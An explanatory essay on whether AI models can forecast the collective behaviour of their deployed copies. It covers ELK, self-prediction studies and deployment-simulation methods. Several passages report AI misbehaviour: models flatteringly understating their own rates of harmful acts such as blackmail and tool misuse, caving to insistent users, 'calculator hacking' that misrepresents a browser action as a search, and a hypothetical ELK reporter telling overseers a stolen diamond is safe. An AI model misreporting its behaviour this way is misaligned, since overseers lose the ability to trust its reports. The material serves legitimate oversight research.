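# Whether an AI Model's Knowledge of Its Own Policy Lets It Predict What Its Copies Collectively Do

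## What it would mean for a model to predict its copies

A company that deploys a large language model runs the same trained network as thousands or millions of separate copies, each working on its own conversation or task. Some effects of such a deployment exist only in the total of what the copies do. The question is whether a model that can say how it would act can also say what that total will be. This matters to AI safety because people who oversee AI systems would like to ask the systems about effects that nobody has noticed yet. The question draws on research into how well models predict themselves, the mathematics of large populations, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI to report honestly what it knows, including things that humans cannot check.

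Savings advice is one example. The Decoder's *Millions already use AI chatbots for financial advice* cites a Financial Times report that millions of people plan their retirement with chatbots, and a Lloyds Bank survey in which more than half of respondents had used AI for financial advice. Suppose that ten million savers with $50,000 each consult one model in the same month, after a run of bad economic news, and it advises each of them to move 5% of their savings from stocks into bonds. Moving $2,500 is a cautious, defensible choice for any one saver. But if they all follow the advice, they will sell $25 billion of stock, which may lower the value of the stocks they still hold.

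These numbers are invented, but parts of the picture are real. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* reports that all seven chatbots tested by researchers there gave every hypothetical saver the same 4% withdrawal rate for retirement, which is also the rate conventional planners give. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which most of the models recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, a tilt that could add up across savers. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four GPT models advise 1,000 synthetic clients and called the resulting portfolios homogeneous. That word is a bit strong, since the average pair scored between 0.26 and 0.38 on their measure, where 1 means that two clients hold identical portfolios.

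Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, reran classic herding experiments with language models as the investors. The models relied mostly on their private information and less on market trends, though they did herd when instructed to maximise profit. This is evidence against the idea that copies would cause a crash by following one another. It is weaker evidence about the savers' case, where the copies don't observe each other and make similar choices only because they apply the same rule to the same news.

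Suppose one saver asks whether everybody is getting this advice. An honest copy can say that it would probably advise a similar person the same way, and that many such people probably exist. It can add that prices would tend to fall if ten million people sold at once. But it can't say that ten million people are about to sell, because it has talked to only one saver.

### The five inputs

A model's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each context (the instructions, messages and documents the model is given). The model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and its run-time settings determine this rule. A *copy* is one running instance of the model, with access only to its own context. In *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, writes that instances have "disjoint contexts and do not share memory", and that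 many of them run only long enough to do one subtask, without information about where it fits in the larger task.

Context here includes instructions from the business that deploys the model. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude models should behave, allows these businesses to adjust many of Claude's default behaviours. Two products can therefore act quite differently while running the same policy.

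The *context distribution* is how often each kind of situation reaches the copies. It depends on who uses them and how those people phrase their requests. MIT Sloan describes research by Choukhmane in which women asking for financial advice more often used words like "family" and "grocery", while men more often used words like "crypto" and "growth". Choukhmane attributes about two-thirds of the resulting gender gap in wealth to how men and women wrote their prompts.

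*Collective behaviour* is any fact about what all the copies do taken together, such as a total, a rate or a convention they come to share. The $25 billion of recommended sales is an example. The fall in prices is a consequence of that behaviour, and it also depends on whether savers follow the advice and who is buying.

With these terms, one can write the thing to be predicted as a function:

collective behaviour = F(policy, context distribution, number of copies, interaction structure, initial state)

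The *interaction structure* specifies which copies see or affect which others, and how. The *initial state* is what the copies have already done, said or seen when the forecast begins. Because a policy gives probabilities, F generally returns a probability distribution over possible outcomes.

An audit of seven current models suggests that F depends heavily on the prompts the copies receive, so a model that knew only its own policy would still be missing much of what it needs to predict what they collectively do. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave the models 800 real household profiles and asked what share of savings each household should hold in stocks. When a model got the same prompt twice, its answer moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only the household's stated willingness to take risks changed, the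 recommended share moved by 24 to 35 points.

The same paper traced the whole curve for 100 households by describing each one eleven times, once for each possible answer on a 0–10 risk scale. Each extra point raised the recommended stock share by 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and the rise was close to a straight line through the middle of the scale. The invented savers hold $500 billion between them. If they resemble those households and bad news lowers their average answer by one point, the models' recommended stock holdings fall by roughly $27 billion to $39 billion, even though the policy hasn't changed.

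One saver's answer also reveals little about the distribution. In the US household panel that Bakshi and colleagues used, 41% of people gave a different answer to the risk question two years later, but the average rose only from 1.72 to 1.83 on a four-level scale. A copy that met one of these people could not have seen that so many changed their answers, or that the distribution stayed nearly the same.

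The table sets out how much of F a copy can observe in the savers' case.

| Input | In the savers' case | What one copy can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rule that leads from a saver's profile to a portfolio | Not the rule itself; the copy runs it, and can try to describe how it would act |
| Context distribution | Who asks, with what savings, worries and wording | One draw: its own conversation |
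| Number of copies | Ten million | Nothing, unless someone supplies the figure |
| Interaction structure | No direct contact, but a link through market prices | Only what reaches its context |
| Initial state | Sales that earlier advice has already caused | Public traces, such as prices it looks up |

A copy can also guess, using background knowledge from training. Anthropic encourages a version of this. Because so many people write to Claude, the company describes Claude's responses as "more like policies than individual choices" and suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message before it decides how to answer. This exercise varies the sender but not the message, so it suits harms that add up, where Claude only needs to estimate the average harm per message. For example, Anthropic thinks some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if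 only one sender in a million could misuse the answer. The savers' case is different because a single sale of $2,500 does no noticeable harm, whoever makes it. Harm starts only when total sales pass some threshold, and the total depends on how many messages there are and what the others contain.

A copy carries the policy but lacks nearly all the other information needed to predict what the copies collectively do. The developer can measure much of that information. Anthropic says it can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal, and a developer with logs can count conversations, sample what people ask, and look up what the copies said last week. But the developer holds the policy as a file of weights and finds out what it does mainly by running it. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download also can't observe most of the other inputs.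 Predicting the copies' collective behavior therefore requires combining what the copy and the developer each have.

### Fixed, computable, represented

The argument that a model must know what its copies will do, since they are all the same model, combines three claims that need separate support.

One claim is that the inputs determine the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, because if the five inputs leave nothing out, F determines the result, or at least the probability of each possible result. It is a claim about the world, and would hold even if the model were a lookup table that could not forecast anything.

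Another meaning is that the model could compute the outcome if someone gave it the inputs. This is a claim about ability, and it can be true in one deployment and false in another. If a copy can describe its own advice accurately, and is told how many savers chose each answer on the risk scale and how much money they hold, it can work out the outcome with arithmetic. The calculation may be much harder where copies influence one another. In the worst case, the only way to get the answer is to rerun the whole deployment, which is hardly prediction.

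The third claim is that the model already represents the outcome, meaning that something in its present computation stands for the total. Suppose ten million savers ask for advice this month in one world and ten thousand do in another, and one particular copy receives exactly the same conversation in both. It has the same weights and the same input, so apart from random sampling it goes through the same computation, and nothing inside it can track which world it is in. It may still hold an estimate of the total, even a good one, just as a person can know roughly how many people live in France without counting them. But the estimate will be the same in both worlds, so it will be badly off in at least one of them.

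The argument applies only where the copy's context contains no information about the total. If the copy can see a usage dashboard, or reads news about a wave of AI-advised selling, the two conversations are no longer identical.

Ross and Lo fitted simple statistical models to the advice given to their 1,000 clients. For most of the GPT models, the client's self-reported risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, while income counted for very little. That regularity was in the policy, and anyone with enough queries could have computed it, but it doesn't follow that a copy advising one client had any representation of it. The researchers found it by looking across conversations, which a copy cannot do.

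### The SmartVault and the two reporters

If a model represented the total but didn't report it, getting it to do so would be a case of ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The building has too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate, so an AI runs them. Its core is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Humans judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that score well.

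The weakness is that footage can look good even when the outcome is bad. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it always shows a diamond. Humans would see a diamond in the footage and approve the plan. Yet the predictor got the footage right, and it could hardly have done so without accounting for the tampering somewhere in its computation. This information, which the model uses but does not report, is its latent knowledge.

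The obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Humans train it on easy scenes, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay honest on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would pass this training.

One is the *direct translator*, which converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, for instance, the direct translator checks those points, finds the diamond in a robber's bag and reports that it is there. The other is the *human simulator*, which works out what a human would conclude from watching the predicted footage and gives that as its answer. The two always agree on the easy scenes, so the training data cannot distinguish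 them. (If the human trainers ever make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better, because it copies the mistakes.) When a plan is too clever for humans to follow, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

Part of this carries over well to the savers. Christiano and colleagues want questions about something concrete in the world, with effects that people understand and an answer that can be plainly wrong. "How much stock will people sell this month on your copies' advice?" is such a question.

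The model may not know the savers' total. The paper offers no formal definition of knowledge, and different definitions would classify some cases differently, but it lists signs that a model knows a fact. The fact should affect the loss, which training reduces. Some feature of the model's computation should track the fact, and that tracking should be part of why the model's loss is low. Camera tampering has all of these signs, since a predictor that ignored it would get the footage wrong. The savers' total need not have any of them. A model that learns to give good advice one conversation at a time gets the same loss whether ten thousand people are asking or ten million, so training doesn't push it to develop a feature that tracks the number.

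ELK addresses cases where a model knows something that humans don't. With collective behaviour, the model may not know it either. If a copy has no estimate of the total, a perfect direct translator would correctly report that there is none. This would be a complete success for ELK, but it would not help the savers. The human simulator might do worse by reporting no cause for alarm, since a person reading that one conversation would see suitable advice.

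A developer could also use totals from its logs as labels and train copies to predict new totals from a description of the deployment. This might well be useful, but because the training would teach the model something, a correct prediction afterwards would not be evidence that the model had the knowledge before.

Suppose instead that the developer trains the same network to forecast next month's stock prices, in a market that its own copies' advice has begun to move. The copies' combined behavior now affects the network's score. If the training data contain traces of that behavior, such as trading volumes or reports of what chatbots are recommending, a network that uses them will forecast better than one that doesn't. It could learn to track its copies' combined effect on prices and still give only a forecast of a weak month for stocks when someone asks, which would be latent knowledge in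 the SmartVault sense.

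## How well models predict their own behaviour

A model can calculate the savers' total correctly only if it can accurately describe how a copy would advise them.

A model can have a policy without being able to describe it, just as most English speakers say "big red ball" and never "red big ball" but few can state the rule. A model has a policy in that it responds to a saver's message with advice. Describing the policy means answering questions such as "How often would you tell a nervous 60-year-old to sell stocks?" A model's statement of how it would act in a described situation is called a *self-prediction*. Unlike a person, a model with access to fresh copies of itself can also find out how it would act by sending one of them the 60-year-old's message and reading the reply. Anyone else with access to the model can do the same.

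### Predicting a single answer

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) in *Looking Inward*. They showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict a property of its answer, such as the second character, whether the answer would be an even number, or whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They then ran the prompt in a separate context to see how the model actually answered.

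Before any further training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on tasks left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This improvement could have come entirely from the examples, a record of the model's behaviour that anyone could study. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a different model on the same record. Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's answers correctly only 31.8% of the time. Likewise, GPT-4o was right about its own answers 49.4% of the time, while Llama was right about GPT-4o's answers 36.6% of the time. Giving the other model more examples hardly helped. This is good evidence that the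 trained models had *privileged access*, meaning information about themselves that an outsider with the same record lacks.

Forecasting a total requires probabilities as well as the most likely answers, and the results for probabilities are more mixed. On a task about lists of animals, training cut the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while the outsider's gap was 21.3. But when the task was to predict which side Llama would take in an ethical choice, Llama's gap was 25.3 points and the outsider's was 19.5.

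The trained models also failed on complicated tasks. They couldn't name the main character of a story they were about to write, or tell whether a user's opinion had swayed their answer. Binder and colleagues also tested whether copies of one model can coordinate with each other. Training raised GPT-4o's score from −0.05 to 0, which the researchers still consider low.

They suspect that a trained model answers these questions by internally working out how it would respond to the prompt, then identifying the requested property of that response. Given "Near the summits of Mount", for example, it would produce "Fuji" internally and then report "u" as the second character. That would explain the trouble with stories, since a model that must reply at once cannot work through a whole story internally first.

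*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, without any fine-tuning, models on average predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it across four kinds of task (p = 0.021). In one task, a model had to name the word that would come at a given position in its reply, and the best model was right 60.4% of the time. In another, it had to predict, without reasoning, how it would decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. GPT-5.2's predictions matched its reasoned choices much more closely than its snap decisions did.

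There are two reasons for caution. The rival models had no record of the target's behaviour to learn from, so the target faced an easier contest than in Binder and colleagues' study. The dilemma result also has a simpler explanation. Naphade and colleagues found that asking a different model, Qwen3-32B, for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text, which they think produces a more careful analysis. More careful analysis would probably bring a model's prediction closer to its reasoned answer, whether or not it has any information about itself.

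In one of their tasks, a model wrote ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model had to guess it. Nearly every model succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the task is too easy to show much.

### Predicting a rate across many situations

What a model's copies do in total depends on how often the model does something across many situations, so the most relevant test is in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). Its nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to users, exploiting a flawed scoring rule, lying under pressure, misusing tools, breaking an airline's policy, handing customers over to a human, and seriously harmful acts such as blackmail.

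Each evaluation measures a model's rate of some behaviour in each of many conditions. In the test of giving in to users, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its rate in every condition, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

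The study had twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar fixed their main claims in advance, scored the final test set only once, and dropped cases where the measured rates were too noisy to predict.

| Information given | Who answered, and about whom | Average correlation |
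|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
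| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Nobody; the forecast is their average | +0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour better when they had more information. When a model could see the exact questions, its predictions were no more accurate if it was asked about "you" than if it was asked about capable AI agents in general. Its predictions also matched other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own (+0.25 for other models, +0.27 for itself). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models predict their own behaviour using a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants.

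Models had little individual behaviour to predict on the knowledge test, where they found the same subjects hard and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the particular model. They differed much more on the airline evaluations, where up to about 97% of the variation was specific to the model. On those evaluations, other models' behaviour did not help predict which models would break the airline's policy and when (−0.09), and models' predictions of their own behaviour, made after seeing the opening of each case, were little better (+0.11).

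That is the weakest part of the evidence, though, because the airline test had only seven conditions per model and the models saw just the start of what would become a long interaction. The study is therefore least informative about the kind of behaviour where self-knowledge would be most useful. After allowing for what other models' behaviour already predicts, self-predictions made with the exact questions still added a small correlation of +0.12. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, or just a good reading of the questions.

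The frontier models' bare self-reports were about as accurate as the small models', with a difference of +0.02. The uncertainty range is −0.12 to +0.17, so the frontier models may still be modestly more accurate.

The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they predicted a higher rate for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it deserves a bit less weight than their main findings.

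Blandfort and Pawar tested whether the models know their rates but hide them. They used a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which the respondent says only how many items on a list apply, not which ones. It revealed no hidden knowledge. They accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, but ignorance seems the better explanation for most of the pattern.

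A separate study of everyday tasks, *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result. It scored models on 23 habits, such as when they ask the user questions and whether they state their assumptions. These habits were stable enough that a profile built from half of the tasks identified the right model about 90% of the time. But when 14 of the models were asked to pick the options that best described their own typical behaviour, they picked their most common behaviour for only 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% expected from random choice.

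### Training on one's own record

After Binder and colleagues got large gains from training, Blandfort and Pawar tested on several models whether training could also teach a model how often it behaves in a given way. They first repeated the training on single answers, and it worked. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its next reply rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between its self-reported and measured rates barely moved, from +0.18 to +0.19. The ability to predict a reply to one prompt therefore seems to be separate from the ability to predict general tendencies.

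Models were also trained directly to predict their own rates of behaviour, for example how many out of 100 questions of a given kind they would answer "yes" to. They got much better at this, but the gains didn't spread to most other behaviours.

The training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. The tendency to say yes shifted about five times as far in Llama as in Gemma, and Llama's answers then partly described how it had behaved before training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. A developer could measure the new behaviour, train the model again, and repeat until training no longer changes the behaviour. Gemma nearly reached that point in one round. For a model that changes as much as Llama, each new measurement may be out of date as soon as the model has learned it.

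To explain this, they hypothesise that a single answer is represented in the computation that produces it, so training only has to connect a report to that representation. Under this hypothesis, a rate across many situations isn't represented in any one computation, so training can only add it as a memorised fact. They haven't tested this directly by looking for the rate in the internal activity of a model with open weights.

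### Noticing one's own internal states

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report what is currently happening inside them. Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and told a Claude model that somebody might inject "thoughts" into its internal activity. Lindsey then added the pattern in some trials but not in others, and asked the model whether it detected anything. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected pattern and named the concept about 20% of the time. They often did so before the concept had affected anything they wrote, so in those cases they can't have inferred it from their own words. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

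Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even these successes show a model monitoring itself. In Lindsey's experiment a trial was either normal or tampered with, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd. They added trials in which nobody touched the model's internal activity, but the prompt told it that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts as well. When the models could choose between "the prompt did this" and "somebody altered my activity", they still failed to tell the two apart. (Lindsey's Claude models weren't available for this test.)

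In a related point about Binder and colleagues, they argue that a model that runs a prompt internally has privileged access but need not represent anything about its own states. This matters for theories of introspection but much less for forecasting a total, because an accurate self-prediction is equally useful however the model arrived at it.

A more damaging result for forecasting is that four models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models'. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. It is part of the policy, and it affects how much copies differ when they get the same message. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked the models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when told to write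 a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one.

Two recent surveys are also cautious. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that such access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Asking a fresh copy

A model that can call its own API, the interface through which programs send it prompts, doesn't have to rely on introspection. It can give the case to a fresh copy and see what it does. This is literal self-simulation, whereas Binder and colleagues suspect that models simulate themselves internally.

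Christian and Mazor compared the two approaches in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also ran each case without those details to record the model's actual decision in their absence.

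Adding a person's race and gender moved GPT-4.1's answers by 3.85 on average, measured in log-odds of "yes" against "no". A shift of this size turns an even chance into one of about 98%. Christian and Mazor then asked the model to estimate what it would have decided if it hadn't known the person's race and gender. Its estimates differed from the answers it gave without that information by 9.24 on average. For Qwen, the shift was 1.34 and the error in its estimates was 5.46. Both models would have been closer on average if they had repeated the answers they gave when they knew the person's race and gender.

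When the models instead saw the answer of a copy that had received the case without those details, they mostly adopted it. Of all the methods in the study, this one brought their answers closest to the truly blind ones.

A model's description of its own behaviour can be wrong because the model misunderstands the question, lacks the information, or slants its answer. Giving a copy the actual prompt avoids these errors because the policy itself produces the reply. This also works for long outputs, such as a story, because the copy can write the whole thing.

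However, the models weren't very good at using the tool. When asked what they would have decided without the details, GPT-4.1 called a copy in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. When they did call a copy, they sometimes left in a "he" or "she" that revealed the person's gender, or sent the facts of the case without the question, as if the copy could see the conversation. In a second experiment, on disputes between the user and somebody else, GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

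Running a fresh copy also has limits that better use of the tool wouldn't remove. The copy needs the same settings, instructions and tools as the copies in deployment. Each run samples the policy only once, so estimating a rate takes many runs. Someone also has to supply realistic cases. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write scenarios to stand in for the real ones and measured how the tested models behaved in them. The resulting rates had a correlation of only +0.14 with the rates in the real scenarios, which is worse than simply asking models to predict their behaviour with the exact questions in view. The blackmail evaluation was an exception, at +0.56.

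Self-simulation also gives the model no advantage over its developer, who can run the same copies on the same cases with the same amount of compute. For this reason, Song, Lederman and colleagues would not count self-simulation as introspection.

### What this means for totals

A correlation measures whether a model's predicted rates are higher in situations that produce more of some behaviour, but not whether those rates are too high or too low overall. A model that predicted every rate 19 points too low would still have a correlation of 1, but its forecast of the total could be badly wrong.

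Suppose that a model's error in each situation consists of a shared bias *b*, which is the same everywhere, and a separate error that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. For *N* copies, the error in the forecast total is then

error in total = *N* × *b* + the sum of the separate errors

With many different situations, the separate errors largely cancel. The bias adds up in full.

Suppose that ten million savers get sound advice from copies of a model and argue with it, and that the copies give in 25% of the time. Blandfort and Pawar found that bare self-reports understated harmful behaviour by 19 percentage points on average. With that bias, the model's estimate would be 6%, or 600,000 savers instead of 2.5 million. Asking a thousand copies and averaging their answers wouldn't help, because they all run the same policy and share its bias. Repeated self-reports in the same study were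 already consistent, agreeing with each other at 0.8 to 0.95.

The bias also isn't simple to subtract, because it varies by topic. It reached 42 points for tool misuse, and it reverses for behaviours where a high rate reflects well on the model.

Asking a model about AI agents in general removes most of the understatement and identifies the risky situations at least as well. For behaviour that models share, this could give a decent forecast of what the copies will do. But it adds a new error, the difference between this model and a typical one, which doesn't average out either. If the typical assistant gives in to 25% of savers and this one gives in to 35%, the forecast is too low by a million people.

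Running the model on real messages avoids both problems. If a developer drew 10,000 savers' messages at random from its logs and gave each to a fresh copy, it could estimate a 25% rate with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, or roughly 43,000 savers in ten million. Some of the messages would have to include the saver's objection, since the copies can only give in after a saver objects.

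## Adding up copies that never interact

The total across copies is easiest to forecast when each copy handles one conversation and nothing it writes changes what any other copy sees.

Take an action that a copy either performs or doesn't, such as telling a saver to sell everything. Let *N* be the number of conversations, *f(c)* the share of them that belong to kind *c*, and *p(c)* the chance that the policy produces the action in a conversation of that kind. There are *N* × *f(c)* conversations of kind *c*, and on average they produce *N* × *f(c)* × *p(c)* cases. Adding up all the kinds gives

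expected count = *N* × Σ *f(c)* × *p(c)*

where Σ stands for the sum over every kind of context. To forecast an amount instead of a count, one replaces *p(c)* with the average amount per conversation, which is how ten million sales of $2,500 came to $25 billion.

Suppose a model has 10 million conversations in a month. In 99.9% of them, the chance that it takes a particular harmful action is one in a million. In the other 0.1%, where users have asked it to play a reckless trader, the chance is one in a thousand.

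10,000,000 × (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 20

The ordinary conversations and the role-play each contribute about ten cases, although there are 999 times as many ordinary conversations. The next month, the role-play prompt becomes popular and its share rises to 1%. The expected count is now about 110, with 100 from the role-play.

The policy hasn't changed, so even a perfect description of it would fit both months equally well.

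Evaluators sometimes use a shorter version. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of queries by a single average failure rate. This gives the right answer as long as the mix of prompts is the same in deployment as in the test. In the example, using the first month's rate would miss 90 of the second month's 110 cases.

The calculation also requires a probability for each action. Self-reports that are off by many percentage points are no use for a one-in-a-million action, so in practice somebody has to run the model and measure how often it takes that action.

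### Where the frequencies come from

A developer's logs contain the frequencies, but they hold too many conversations for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system that uses AI assistants to sort millions of conversations into groups and show analysts the broad patterns. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio, describes the system's steps. A model summarizes what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system then clusters similar requests and discards clusters with too few chats (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users. Another model checks the cluster summaries for private information.

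Discarding small clusters protects users, but it can also hide the contexts that matter most to the sum. An analyst will see the first month's 10,000 role-play conversations if they form one cluster. But if they fall into 250 kinds of 40 conversations each, the system could discard them all, and the analysis would omit the contexts that account for half of the expected harmful cases.

OpenAI also has reasoning models search its logs for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and judge whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. It then groups the results by theme, which can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to count.

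A random sample of real conversations can replace the table of frequencies. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model then graded the reply for misbehaviour. Each kind of conversation turns up in a random sample about as often as in the logs, so the share of bad replies estimates Σ *f(c)* × *p(c)* without anyone having to define the kinds.

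They tried this on several releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Over three releases, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

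The correlation of 0.91 somewhat overstates how well the method predicts. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast would get the order roughly right. Williams and colleagues compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with a baseline that assumed every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. Their forecasts were closer in only 11 of the 20 categories, and they found no overall advantage. The forecasts did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the baseline in eight of those 11 categories.

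Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live product, not from stale conversations. Without those differences, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. But usage didn't shift much between these releases, and the researchers warn that new tools or world events could shift it. For example, last quarter's logs may not include a month of bad economic news like the savers' month. The sample also left out enterprise customers and API traffic, so it provides little evidence about copies that run inside other companies' products.

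The closest evidence on how well a model could guess the frequencies without any logs comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to share their chats. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. One might have expected a larger increase, because OpenAI had worried that people who volunteer their chats would be untypical of those with sensitive questions, and that usage had changed since the chats were collected.

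A model trained on public conversations might therefore be able to approximate what people ask. But the experiment gave the newer models actual conversations to respond to, whereas a model working from memory would have to invent them. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, behaviour in invented scenarios was only weakly related to behaviour in real ones.

The number of copies, *N*, is hard for a model to estimate because its training data mostly end before its release. The data may include reports that people send chatbots billions of queries a day, but those figures describe earlier models. If the model's estimate of *N* is three times too high, its forecast of the total will be too.

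### Actions too rare to see in testing

Replaying conversations also has a blind spot. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million. If each of *N* independent conversations has the same chance *p* of producing some action, then

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

because (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that every conversation goes without it. For a one-in-10-million action, this comes to about 10% over 1 million conversations, 63% over 10 million and 99.995% over 100 million. So a test of a million conversations will usually miss an action that is nearly certain to happen in deployment.

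Behavior that never appears in testing can still occur thousands of times in deployment. If a developer tests a million conversations and finds no cases, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in a million, which would allow up to about 3,000 cases in a billion conversations.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from a small test by estimating each query's probability of producing the bad output. Testers usually record only whether it did. This probability is often small but above zero, even when the model nearly always refuses. It varies between queries, and much of the risk comes from the few queries where it is highest, so they studied how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases.

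Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 test queries have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the bad output, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 about 1 in 60. In symbols, −log(−log *p*) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten riskiest queries in each test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows.

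They tested the method on Claude models with queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of the highest chance that any single query would produce a bad output were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, the figure was 72%. They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output in the batch. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical model.

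A forecast that is off by a factor of 20 can still be useful if it distinguishes a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. But the study extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude. It also drew the test and "deployment" queries from the same source, so it forecast the effect of a larger *N* with *f(c)* held fixed. In the example above, the expected count rose from 20 to 110 with no change in *N*.

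Estimating the chance for a single query can take thousands of samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often, sampled from this altered model, and corrected for the change. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counted as one-thousandth of a case. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the chances of still rarer outputs, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, by splitting each rare event into a chain of more likely steps and multiplying their probabilities.

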